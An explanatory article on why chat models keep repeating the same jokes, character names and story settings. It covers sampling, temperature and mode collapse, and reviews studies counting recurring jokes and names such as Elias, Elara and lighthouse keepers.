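# Recurring jokes, character names and story templates in the creative output of chat models

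## How a chat model picks a joke or a name, and what a taste would be

A chat model is a program that answers written requests in ordinary language. When a request leaves the content open ("tell me a joke", "write a story"), the same few answers keep coming back. An early version of ChatGPT drew most of its jokes from a set of 25. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) documents that characters in chat models' stories are very often named Elias or Elara. There are two main explanations. One is that training has narrowed the range of answers the model draws from, so an answer that was once only slightly more likely than the others now appears nearly every time. The other is that the model has a stable taste for the things it repeats, which would also show elsewhere, such as when it judges stories somebody else wrote. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how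 a model chooses a word.

### From a prompt to a word

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. Given the text so far, it computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is a probability for each token, and these probabilities add up to one. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against the common phrase "predict the next best word", because the model doesn't supply a best word. Choosing a word from the probabilities is a separate step.

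The program usually chooses the next token by sampling. Aboulalaâ pictures this as a dart landing at random on a line of length one, divided into pieces whose lengths equal the tokens' probabilities. If "Elias" has probability 0.5 after the words "The keeper's name was", the dart hits its piece half the time. The program adds the chosen token to the text, computes new probabilities and samples again, until it draws a token that marks the end.

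The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a repeated joke is more striking than a repeated name. A name takes a token or two, so one heavily favoured token can be enough to make it recur. For a 30-token joke to appear word for word in half of all requests, its tokens need an average probability of about 0.977. The uncertainty may well be in the first few words, with the rest almost certain once the model has produced a familiar opening.

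Before the draw, the software can sharpen or flatten the probabilities with a setting called temperature. It divides every logit by a number $T$:

$$p_T(v)=\frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

This amounts to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives its hero one name 50% of the time and each of fifty other names 1% of the time, with each name a single token for simplicity. At temperature 0.5, the most common name's share rises to 98%, and at 2 it drops to 12%. As the temperature approaches zero, its share approaches 100%.

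Greedy decoding reaches that limit by always taking the most probable next token, so the model in the example would use only the first name. It would do so even if that name had a probability of 3% and the next most likely name 2%. Greedy output therefore helps to identify a model's default, the answer it gives most often when the prompt leaves the choice open, but doesn't show how much more likely the default is than the alternatives. With longer answers, it may not even identify the default, since the best token at each step need not lead to the most probable answer overall. Requesting temperature 0 also doesn't always reduce variation in practice. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) requested it from 105 models over the internet, and 47 of them returned answers as varied as before.

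Many services also drop the least likely tokens. The most common method, top-p sampling, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 0.9. With that threshold, ten of the fifty rarer names in the example would never appear.

### How a chat model comes about

The first stage of training produces a base model, which only predicts text. For Olmo 3, whose training data and intermediate versions are public, this stage covered about six trillion tokens (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*). At each position in the text, training raises the probability of the token that came next. A model scores best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so a word that follows 45% of similar passages should get a probability of 45%. A base model is awkward to use because it adds to a request as often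 as it answers one.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the pretrained model to answer requests. The training method is much the same as before, but the data are now example requests paired with example answers, about 2.2 million pairs for the Instruct version of Olmo 3. Many of the answers came from other chat models, so one model's habits can pass to the next.

In preference tuning, people or other models judge which of two answers is better, and training raises the probability of the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, then adjust the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the chat model's probabilities directly from the pairs. Olmo 3 Instruct's DPO training used about 260,000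 pairs. Each judgement usually compares answers to a single request, so a joke isn't penalised for being repeated to many other users.

A further round of reinforcement learning often follows, on tasks where a program can check the answer. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, describes the same order of SFT, preference tuning and then reinforcement learning. Post-training covers all training after the base model.

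### Mode collapse

A loss of variety in a model's output is usually called mode collapse. The mode of a distribution is its most probable outcome. The term comes from work on image generators. In his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), Goodfellow uses it for a generator that turns many random inputs into the same picture. He writes that complete collapse is rare but partial collapse, such as many views of one dog, is common. In Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a researcher who writes as Janus applied the term to language models. There it means that the output distribution is concentrated on a few answers when many would be equally good.

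Definitions of collapse differ in what they compare the model with. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, compare the model's answers with all the plausible ones, whereas Karouzos and colleagues compare a tuned model with its own base model. If a base model already gave most of its heroes the same name and the chat model did the same, the chat model would count as collapsed under the first definition but not the second.

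*Mysteries of mode collapse* argues that mode collapse differs from a low temperature, so a user can't undo it by turning the temperature up. A higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely whether or not they make sense. Suppose one token has probability 0.99, ten sensible alternatives share 0.009, and 50,000 absurd ones share the last 0.001. At temperature 2, the favourite falls to 12%, but the sensible alternatives rise to only about 4% in total, and the absurd tokens take the remaining 84%.

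A model with a narrow distribution can still write something unusual. The exponential in the softmax is never zero, so every token keeps some probability, and a name with one chance in ten thousand should turn up about once in ten thousand stories. (Top-p sampling can remove that chance, but it acts only when a token is drawn and doesn't change the model.) Training against a reward need not change this. Such training commonly includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best solution then gives a non-zero probability to every answer that had one at the start. The paper presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse, but that is too strong, because an answer's probability could still fall to one in a trillion.

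The probabilities also depend on the prompt, which matters more in practice. A model that never names a character Doreen by default can still write a story about Doreen on request. Parikh calls answers that a model can give but rarely does "dormant".

### Two ways to put a number on it

The collision probability is the chance that two items drawn at random from a model's output, such as two character names, are the same. If a sample contains $N$ names in all, and a particular name occurs $c$ times, it is

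$$\frac{\sum c(c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

with the sum running over all the different names. The first draw hits a given name with probability $c/N$. One copy is then gone, so the second draw hits it with probability $(c-1)/(N-1)$, and adding up over the names gives the formula. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, use the measure under the label Slop Ratio and identify it as a version of Simpson's index, an older measure of concentration. It is 0 when every name is different and 1 when all characters share one, and nobody has to draw up a list of suspect names beforehand.

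For the model with one name at 50% and fifty at 1%, a long run of output has a collision probability of 0.5² + 50 × 0.01², or 0.255, and the favourite contributes 0.25 of it. (A sample of 100 names split in exactly these proportions would give 0.2475, because a name that occurs once cannot collide with itself.) Under greedy decoding, the same model's collision probability is 1.

Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable the next item is, in bits:

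$$H=-\sum p\log_2 p$$

The same model has an entropy of 3.8 bits, equal to that of an even choice among 14 names, but its collision probability is that of an even choice among about four. Rare names raise entropy much more than they lower collision probability. If 5,000 names instead of fifty shared the second half of the probability, entropy would climb to 7.1 bits, while collision probability would only fall from 0.255 to 0.250, and half the stories would still have the same hero. Collision probability is therefore the closer measure of a reader's complaint that the hero is Elara again. Entropy is more natural for measuring changes in the whole distribution, and *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply to Janus, defines mode collapse as a fall in entropy together with a large rise in the model's confidence.

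### What would count as a taste

Neither number is enough to tell which reading is right, because a lopsided distribution and a preference look the same as long as the model only writes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model states a choice with a single token, the softmax is the same formula economists use for a person who chooses by utility plus random noise. Every logit is then a utility, and every model "prefers" whatever it writes most. This is true by definition, so it doesn't explain the model's choices.

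A taste here means a preference that stays the same when the question is reworded and that shows in judging and choosing as well as in writing. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats preferences as stable dispositions to choose, leaving aside whether a model feels anything. It also separates what a model states it would prefer from what it picks when it must then carry out the task. A disposition could count as a taste whatever its origin, including post-training. The dispute is over whether a model favors a name or a joke only in one kind of request or across different kinds.

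| Change | If the distribution has narrowed | If there is a taste |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt is reworded | Each wording has its own peak, so the favourite may change | The same favourite returns |
| The favourite is banned | Whatever ranked next for that prompt takes over | The replacement resembles the favourite, and is the same across wordings |
| The language changes | Favourites follow the training examples in each language | The same item, or its counterpart, returns |
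| The model judges instead of writing | The favourite has no special advantage over equally good rivals | The model picks the favourite, whoever wrote it |

None of these tests is conclusive. Zhang and colleagues argue that different prompts collapse to different modes, which is the basis for the first prediction in the table. But *Mysteries of mode collapse* describes "attractors", outputs that a model converges on even after someone has altered the text along the way. A favourite that recurs when "write a story" becomes "please write me a story" is therefore only weak evidence of a taste. The evidence is stronger if the favourite also recurs when the model is asked for an obituary or a film script.

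The effect of banning a favourite name depends on how probability is spread over the other names. In the running example, removing the first name and rescaling leaves fifty names at 2% each, and the repetition is gone. If the second name had stood at 40% and ten others at 1%, the second would jump to 80%. Mozo Quesada and colleagues split the collision probability into a part from names that were already common before the ban and a part from all others, so that a new favourite is not mistaken for variety. Still, a new favourite alone doesn't show whether the model has a taste, since anyone with a taste has a second choice too. A ban in the prompt also changes the prompt's wording, so the model computes new probabilities instead of rescaling the old ones.

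Changing the language is an imperfect test of whether a model has a taste for a name, because names belong to languages. A writer who likes the name Elara in English might sensibly not use it in Japanese, while a model with no such taste could still use it there because its training examples were translated from English. A setting such as a lighthouse makes a fairer test because it is less tied to one language.

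Asking the model to judge stories comes nearest to separating the two. An experimenter shows it two stories of equal quality, only one of which contains the favourite, and asks which is better. The experimenter has to randomise the order of the stories. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) treats a choice that flips when the options trade places as a response to surface form, not a preference. Even with random ordering, a model might favour whatever text it finds most predictable, so the rival story should be about as predictable as the one with the favourite.

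Both readings can be partly true. A model might pick the lighthouse story over its rival 55 times in 100 when it judges the two, but write a lighthouse story 95 times in 100. It would then have a mild taste for lighthouse stories, and narrowing would account for most of the repetition.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) raises the possibility that a model follows different rankings in different conversations, even though its pooled answers look like a single stable preference. Pooling can also make consistent rankings look incoherent. Suppose a model ranks three jokes A, B, C in a third of conversations, B, C, A in another third, and C, A, B in the rest. Each ranking is consistent, but in the pooled choices A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

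## How often chat models repeat the same jokes

The most detailed count of a chat model's jokes dates from January 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) asked it for a joke a thousand times, and 25 jokes made up about 90% of the answers. There is no later count on that scale for a newer model, so later evidence comes from small comparisons and from measurements of other things.

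### A thousand requests to ChatGPT

Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for jokes using ten wordings, such as "I would love to hear a joke". They opened a new conversation for each request so that earlier jokes could not influence later ones. ChatGPT had no API at the time, so they sent the requests through the website, which accepted at most 74 an hour. They collected 1,008 jokes in total. One wording, which asked whether ChatGPT knew any good jokes, sometimes produced several at once, but the wording made no other noticeable difference.

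Jentzsch and Kersting removed exact duplicates, which left 348 texts. Ignoring opening phrases and differences in line breaks reduced these to 128. They then merged texts that make the same pun in different words, such as a bicycle that falls over because it is "two-tired" and one that can't stand up for the same reason. They ended with 25 recurring jokes and fewer than a hundred answers that fitted none of them.

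| Joke | Times told | Share of 1,008 |
|---|---|---|
| The scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field | 140 | 13.9% |
| The tomato that turned red when it saw the salad dressing | 122 | 12.1% |
| The maths book that was sad because it had too many problems | 121 | 12.0% |
| The scientists who don't trust atoms, which make up everything | 119 | 11.8% |
| The cookie that saw a doctor because it felt crumbly | 79 | 7.8% |
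| The other 20 recurring jokes | 339 | 33.6% |
| All other answers | 88 | 8.7% |

The paper's totals differ slightly. It reports that the 25 jokes cover 917 answers, but elsewhere that 909 answers are identical to one of them, and the counts in its full list (used in the table) add up to 920. Each total is 90% or 91% of the 1,008 answers. The paper also reports that the top four jokes make up more than half, which is true only of the grouped jokes. The top four appear 502 times, which is 54.7% of 917 but 49.8% of all 1,008.

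The full list of counts gives a collision probability of about 0.076, so two jokes picked at random from the sample are the same about once in 13 times. An even choice among 13 jokes would give the same figure. ChatGPT in early 2023 therefore repeated a handful of jokes often, but no single joke dominated.

Jentzsch and Kersting suspected that ChatGPT might be picking from a list of jokes that its developers had stored. If it had picked evenly from 25 jokes, each would have come up about 37 times, and nearly all the counts would have fallen between 20 and 55. The actual counts range from 5 to 140, which rules out even picking, though a list that favored some jokes over others could still produce these counts.

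About half of the remaining answers are variations on the 25 jokes. In one, a duck replaces the chicken that crosses the playground to get to the other slide. Another keeps the set-up of the maths book joke but loses the pun, with a physics book that is sad because it has many formulas to memorise and few friends to share them with.

One of the remaining jokes, which ChatGPT told twice, combines two existing ones: a man puts his money in the blender because he wants to make time fly. In the originals, a man blends his money to make liquid assets, or his watch to make time fly. (Jentzsch and Kersting trace the first half to a joke about money in the freezer, but the liquid assets joke, also on their list, is a closer match.) Both punchlines begin with "He wanted to make". Unlike a program that picks whole jokes from a list, a model that writes one token at a time could continue with either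 punchline after those words, and one unlucky draw is enough to make it finish the wrong joke.

The 25 jokes were old, and Jentzsch and Kersting found all of them online in the same wording. All but one of the 1,008 responses used a question-and-answer format, and nearly all depended on a pun.

### Explaining and recognising the jokes

A model could repeat these jokes without understanding how they work, so Jentzsch and Kersting next asked ChatGPT to explain each of the 25. They judged 23 explanations accurate. ChatGPT pointed out that "two-tired" sounds like "too tired", and it explained the chicken that crosses the road as an anti-joke, which is funny because the expected punchline never comes. For the chicken in the playground, it noted the twist on the familiar joke about the other side but wrongly claimed that "slide" was a pun on sliding in baseball. It also gave a wrong explanation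 of the joke about the man who keeps "cold hard cash" in the freezer.

ChatGPT also explained jokes that don't work. One of the few jokes it made up was about a cookie that goes to the gym "to get a-cookie-dized". Asked why this was funny, it described a play on "categorized", which makes no sense. Jentzsch and Kersting conclude that ChatGPT would give a made-up explanation rather than respond that it had found no pun.

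The score of 23 out of 25 covers only the jokes that ChatGPT told most often, and nearly all of them are simple puns. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) tested explanations of 600 jokes, 150 from each of four types, and found that none of the leading models explained every type reliably. The models had probably seen most of these jokes in training, though seldom with an explanation. Having seen a joke's text evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can correctly explain why it is funny.

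In their last experiment, Jentzsch and Kersting rewrote the 25 jokes and asked ChatGPT what kind of sentence each version was. In some versions they removed the pun, in some they replaced the odd topic (the scarecrow became a scientist), and in some they merged the question and answer into one statement.

| Version | Number | Called a joke | Called possibly funny | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
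| Original | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Without the pun | 19 | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Without the pun or the odd topic | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| As a statement, with the pun | 25 | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| As a statement, without the pun | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The form mattered about as much as the pun. ChatGPT still labelled it a joke when the scientists distrusted atoms "because they tend to lie", which has no pun. But the plain statement that the tomato turned red because it saw the salad dressing was not labelled a joke. The paper describes the last version in the table as keeping the odd topics, but the sentences in that version are about scientists, children and teachers, so they had lost everything that made the originals look like jokes.

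The question "What kind of sentence is that" probably made ChatGPT look worse at recognizing jokes than it was. It invites an answer about grammar, and calling the tomato line a declarative sentence is correct whether or not the model recognized the pun. The experiment measured recognition, so it also leaves open whether ChatGPT preferred its 25 jokes to others. Nobody asked ChatGPT to choose between the scarecrow joke and a pun it seldom told.

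### What newer models tell

Two years later, Heimersheim (2025), in *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, sent "Tell me a funny joke" to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three answered with the atoms joke, and the only difference in the joke itself was an added "anymore" from o3.

One answer per model is a tiny sample, but if each model had drawn its joke at ChatGPT's 2023 rates, the chance of three identical jokes would have been below 1%. For an even chance of three atoms jokes, each model would have to tell that joke about 79% of the time. The match suggests that the models' choice of joke had become more concentrated since 2023. The evidence is weaker than these figures imply, because someone who got three different jokes would probably not have posted the comparison.

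Heimersheim then asked each model for five more jokes. Among these fifteen, there was only one match. Claude and Gemini both produced the joke that skeletons don't fight each other because they don't have the guts. If all three models tended to produce the same jokes in general, more of these should have matched. The result looks more like all three are very likely to produce the same first joke but differ in which jokes come next. It doesn't rule out that each model tends towards its own kind of joke.

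All three models also gave the same answer when asked for their "#1 fact about the ocean", which was that it produces at least half of the world's oxygen. Claude and Gemini considered several other facts in their written reasoning before choosing this one, so a model can give a default answer even after listing alternatives. The models' answers varied more when they were asked for a dish to cook. Replies to the post offered competing explanations for the shared joke, including that newer models had learned it from published conversations with older ones and that raters everywhere find the same few inoffensive jokes funny.

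Chat models can favour different jokes when the request is worded differently. For Axios' *AI asks* (2025), reporters gave five chatbots the prompt "Tell me the funniest joke you know", and none told the atoms joke. ChatGPT told one about a neutron that drinks for free, Gemini one about three logicians in a bar, and Grok one about a baby on a bus. Claude and Meta AI both told a joke about a library visitor who wants a book on Pavlov's dogs and Schrödinger's cat. This suggests that the atoms joke is not these models' favourite in the ordinary sense, although the chatbots may have been running newer versions than the ones Heimersheim used, which could account for part of the change.

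The ten wordings used in 2023 all asked for any joke, whereas Axios asked for the best one. That may be why rewording made no difference among those ten but a large difference in Axios's case.

Asking for a joke on a specific topic doesn't always prevent repetition. Midwest Frontier AI, a consultant's blog, asked GPT-5 for a joke about coffee and got the one in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged, which is number 14 on the 2023 list. Giving the model a character to play doesn't always help either. In *Persona Generators* (2026), a language model told jokes in the roles of many simulated people. With conventional ways of describing these people, the jokes clustered around a few formats, and the recurring ones included the skeleton and atom jokes.

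Small open models tell the same jokes. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) includes ten answers from Mistral-12B after supervised fine-tuning alone. Three contain the atoms joke, and four contain one about a chicken at a séance.

No published tally of jokes by 2026 models is comparable in size to the one from 2023. The largest recent sample is in *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, 2026), which collected 32 answers to each of 100 joke prompts, or 3,200 jokes per model. But it used older models with seven to nine billion parameters, and it measured variety by the average similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. This score can show that one set of jokes is more varied than another, but not how many different jokes a set contains or which ones recur.

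The closest available measurement for 2026 models covers open requests of many kinds, not just jokes. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, drew 64 answers to each of 100 such requests and used a trained classifier to group equivalent answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an average of 2.8 different answers per request. At the 2023 rates, 64 requests for a joke would be expected to produce about 17 of ChatGPT's 25 jokes, plus a few others. Jokes may be more or less varied than answers to the average request, so this comparison doesn't prove that models' jokes have become less varied since 2023, but it gives no sign that newer models repeat themselves less. The paper's examples for "Tell me a dad joke" again include the jokes about the skeletons and the scarecrow.

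One likely reason for the missing count is the work of deciding which texts are the same joke, as Jentzsch and Kersting did to get from 128 texts to 25. Kayser-Bril (2025), in *Are all LLMs the same?*, mentions users' complaints about predictable jokes but compared lists of historical events instead, since a program can match dates far more easily than meanings. Two ChatGPT lists shared 18 events in 100 on average, while a ChatGPT list and a Gemini list shared 14. On this task, at least, switching to another company's model added only slightly more variety than asking the same model again.

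### Retelling and inventing

Unlike most creative writing, jokes are seldom made up on the spot, even by people. Jentzsch and Kersting point out that humans mostly pass on jokes they have heard. Their study has no human comparison group, so it can't show how far ChatGPT departed from human habit. If a thousand people were each asked for a joke, a few jokes would presumably also come up very often, though perhaps 25 jokes wouldn't make up nine-tenths of the answers. People can also remember who has heard a joke, whereas a chat model normally starts a new conversation with no record of the last one.

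Because a retold joke is memorised text, a few words determine which joke the model tells. As worded in the 2023 list, 24 of the 25 jokes begin with "Why". If the next word is "don't", the joke is about scientists, oysters, seagulls or skeletons, and scientists account for 119 of these 158 answers. After "Why did the", about a quarter of the answers are the scarecrow joke and slightly fewer are the tomato joke. A strong preference at one or two tokens is therefore enough to make a model repeat a whole joke, just as it is for a name.

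The request may also call for an old joke. In everyday speech, "tell me a joke" more often means "tell me one you know" than "make one up", and a well-known joke is a correct answer to that. In GZERO Media's *Is Claude funny now?*, Claude tells the atoms joke after some banter in the voice of Generation X, and adds that it is "a bit of a classic". This reading of the request would explain why the jokes are old, but not why there are so few, since there are far more than 25 well-known jokes.

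Jentzsch and Kersting also asked for a few jokes on topics less likely to have a stock joke. When they asked for one about machine learning, ChatGPT wrote about an algorithm that crosses the road to get to the other side of the training data set. Repeated requests produced jokes about a pessimistic algorithm with a negative bias and a neural network in therapy for overfitting. The answers to these requests varied but kept the question-and-answer form, and they were weaker as jokes. One, about a cat that raises its paw to catch a snowflake, had no comic element.

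In 2023, ChatGPT could vary its jokes, but the ones it invented tended to be worse. The repetition counts as mode collapse only if many other answers would have been equally good. Many old puns that ChatGPT rarely or never told were as good as the ones it repeated, though most of the jokes it invented were not. Names in stories are a clearer test, because a request for a story doesn't call for a well-known name, and an unusual one doesn't make the story worse.

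## How often the same names and settings recur in stories

When a story request specifies neither names nor a setting, thousands of each would work equally well. Two studies from 2026 counted which ones chat models choose. Hamilton and Mimno asked four models for a story with no other instructions. Mozo Quesada and colleagues asked a larger set of models for stories in four languages and gave them a few things to include.

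### Twenty thousand stories from bare prompts

Hamilton and Mimno tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and Olmo 3 7B Think. They chose small models to get more stories for their money (the whole set cost $180), and they report, without figures, that larger models from the same families behave similarly. They gave each model five prompts, 1,000 times each. The shortest was "Write a story", and the other four only added "please" or "me" or replaced "write" with "tell". This produced 20,000 stories averaging 640 words.

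Hamilton and Mimno had another model, GPT-5.4 Nano, pick out the characters' first names, the settings and the professions in every story, rather than searching for a list of suspect names. They checked that each item appeared in the text. They then split phrases such as "lighthouse keeper" into single words and, for each story, kept only the word in each category that was most common in the whole collection. After dropping words that only one of the four models had used, and some that made no sense, they had 71 names, 247 words for places and 345 for professions.

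Hamilton and Mimno then looked at how many stories the most common words in each category cover. The first few words cover many stories, and each further word adds fewer. To find where the coverage curve bends, they used changepoint analysis, a statistical method for finding where a series changes its behaviour. They call the 11 words before that point the core.

At least one of 11 core words appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" is in 51.2% and "keeper" in 48.1%. The three core names are Elias (26.5%), Mara (16.7%) and Elara (13.1%). The other six words are clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor, which each appear in 1.9% to 6.6% of stories. A second group has 50 words, including Marcus, "village" and "attic", and 98% of the stories contain at least one word from either group. Nearly half combine a name, a profession and a place from the two groups.

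The paper reports that "lighthouse", "Elias" and "keeper" appear "in some combination" in 66.6% of the stories, which must mean that each of those stories contains at least one of the three words. Elias appears in 26.5% of stories, so all three words can't appear together in more than that. Nor can 66.6% of stories contain at least two of the words, because the words' separate shares would then add up to at least 133%, and they add up to 126%. Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?* misreported the figure in June 2026, saying that Elias the lighthouse keeper appeared in two-thirds of the stories.

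The models differ more in their use of names than the paper's abstract suggests. It describes the models as differing little, which may be true of the core as a whole. The table gives mentions per million words, with a collection of 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021 for comparison.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | Olmo 3 7B Think | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
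| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |
| keeper | 4,185 | 1,777 | 899 | 714 | 7.2 |

Elias appears mostly in Gemini's stories, Mara almost entirely in GPT's, and Elara mostly in Olmo's. Claude Haiku rarely uses any of these names, but it mentions lighthouses more than the other models do and titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

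The pooled percentages therefore understate how often a user of one model sees the same names. Mara appears in 3,345 of the 20,000 stories (16.7%), but the other three models use the name so rarely that at least 3,000 of those stories must be GPT-5.4 Mini's, so the name appears in more than 60% of that model's stories.

The lighthouse is a better example of a default that models from different companies share. Even GPT-5.4 Mini, which mentions lighthouses least, does so about 240 times as often as the novels. The gap is much smaller for some of the other core words. The generated stories mention mayors and bakers only seven or eight times as often as the novels do, but a story with a baker counts towards the 88.3% just as one about Elias does.

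Novels are much longer than these stories, so Hamilton and Mimno also counted the core words in 272,600 stories, averaging about 675 words, that people wrote for the Reddit forum WritingPrompts. "Lighthouse" appears in 235 of them (0.09%), Elias in 50 and Elara in three. At most 1.4% of the Reddit stories contain any of the 11 core words, compared with 88.3% of the generated ones.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Hamilton and Mimno picked the 11 words because they were common in the models' stories, and any such list will look rarer elsewhere. The Reddit writers were also answering a premise that another user had posted, which often left them less choice of setting. Neither point comes close to explaining why a lighthouse turns up in half of one collection and in fewer than one in a thousand stories of the other. (Where the models got these words is a separate question,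 which a later section takes up.)

### Names in four languages

Mozo Quesada and colleagues avoided having to choose a word list by measuring the collision probability of the characters' names. Their prompts gave five pictograms, as an image or a list of words, and asked for a story using all five in order. Each model wrote about 200 stories with no instructions about names, 40% of them in English and 20% each in Spanish, French and German. The researchers tested 11 different models but list 20, because they count several again when tested with images or with written reasoning switched on.

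On average, a model gave its most common name to 20.9% of its named characters, and its five most common names to 45.5%. The mean collision probability was 7.3%, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 14 names. This is coincidentally close to the 7.6% for ChatGPT's jokes in 2023. The probability varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was at 18.8%, equivalent to choosing evenly among about five names, while Qwen 3.5 9B was at 1.4% when it received the pictograms as an image.

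These averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which used proper names in only 12% of its stories. Its other characters mostly went by a role or a word from the prompt. Only about 30 of its characters had names, too few for its collision probability of 2.8% to mean much.

The favourite name differs from model to model here too. Gemini used Elias 75 times and Qwen 3.6 35B used Elara 74 times, while DeepSeek V4 Flash preferred Leo and GPT-5.4 Nano preferred Mira. Gemma 3 27B had the oddest favourite, Tiber. It gave that name to 68 characters, 67 of them in its roughly 80 English stories. Tiber ranks second among all the English names in the study, with 12.3% of characters, in large part because three of the 20 "models" are versions of Gemma 3 27B.

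Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared languages by taking the 50 most common names in each and dividing the number of names two lists shared by the number of different names across both. The average over the six pairs of languages was 0.094, or about nine shared names per pair. The most common names overlap more. Elara, Elias and Leo are among the top five in all four languages, and Elara is first or second in each.

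If narrowing is the whole explanation, favourite names should follow the training examples in each language. Tiber fits that, since it appears only as Tiberius in German and not at all in Spanish or French. Gemini's Elias looks more like a stable preference, since it ranks first in English, French and German and second, behind Elian, in Spanish. But it may recur simply because it is a usable name in all four languages. Elara is harder to explain this way because it is rare among real people, but translated training examples could have carried it from English into the other languages.

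The researchers also compared the names in the stories with official registers of first names to see whether the models were just reproducing real-life popularity. They used US births in 2008, French births in 2020, Berlin births in 2023 and a cumulative count for Spain.

| Language | Most common name in the stories | Top five in the stories | Most common name in the register | Top five in the register |
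|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Elara, 18.0% | 47.1% | Jacob, 0.7% | 3.1% |
| French | Leo, 16.6% | 39.3% | Leo, 0.7% | 3.2% |
| German | Elias, 10.0% | 34.2% | Sophie, 1.0% | 4.7% |
| Spanish | Leo, 9.2% | 27.0% | Maria, 12.3% | 25.5% |

Leo, in French, is the only name in any language that ranks in the top five for both characters and babies. Even so, one in six characters in the French stories is called Leo, compared with fewer than one in a hundred babies. In English, only about half of the characters have a name that appears anywhere in the US baby-name lists from 1880 to 2008.

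Spanish is an exception, which the paper does not discuss. The five most common names in the pooled stories cover about a quarter of the characters, and the five most common in the register cover about a quarter of the people, so names are hardly more repetitive in the stories than in Spain. This is probably partly because the comparison uses only the first of a person's given names, which would turn every María Carmen into a María. The Spanish stories are unusual in which names recur. Single models can still be more repetitive than the pool, as Gemini is.

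Registers are only a rough standard for judging names in fiction. Parents choose names without knowing what thousands of other parents will choose, whereas a novelist usually avoids giving two characters the same name and may want one that sounds unusual. The American figures are also from 2008, and fashions have changed since.

### What happens with more detailed prompts

A bare prompt like "Write a story" is a good way to find a model's default, because nothing in it points to the sea and the lighthouse has to come from the model. But Hamilton and Mimno's five wordings differ by only a word or two, so they are a poor test of whether the model has a general preference for lighthouses. Hamilton and Mimno mention in a footnote that more complex prompts gave similar results, but they publish no figures.

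Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Elias was its most common character name in each. The first study used bare prompts, while the second study's prompts listed five things to include and were mostly in other languages. Judging from the model's collision probability, about 40% of its named characters in the second study were called Elias. This is a much larger change of prompt than adding "please", so the two studies together are somewhat better evidence of a stable preference than either alone, although both still asked for a story. The GPT models give less support. GPT-5.4 Mini used Mara most often with bare prompts, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano used Mira about twice as often as Mara when given the pictograms.

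Bare prompts seem to exaggerate how alike stories are overall. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues left out the pictograms, the average similarity between stories rose from 0.271 to 0.312, on a scale where identical texts score 1, and the share of near-duplicates rose from 38% to 71%. Showing the pictograms as an image instead of listing them in words reduced name collisions in four of five models, most of all in Qwen 3.5 9B, where they fell from 13.5% to 1.4%. The exception was Gemma, which wrote about Tiber either way. In the four models tested with and without reasoning, collisions were between 0.1 and 2.6 percentage points higher when the model reasoned in writing before starting the story.

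Extra detail can also make repetition worse. Voss, in *AI Names*, began counting after noticing that Claude kept suggesting the surname Voss for characters. The test consisted of asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a name for a character in a novel, 100 times for each of several descriptions. The answers included these:

| Character | Most common full name | Most common first name |
|---|---|---|
| A software developer | Marcus Chen, 100 | Marcus, 100 |
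| A woman living in York, UK | Eleanor Hartley, 50 | Eleanor, 100 |
| A man living in York, UK | Thomas Hargreaves, 35 | Thomas, 99 |
| A spaceship pilot | Kira Voss, 31 | Kira, 66 |
| A plumber | Mario Castellano, 17 | Frank, 47 |
| The protagonist | Mara Chen, 11 | Elena, 40 |

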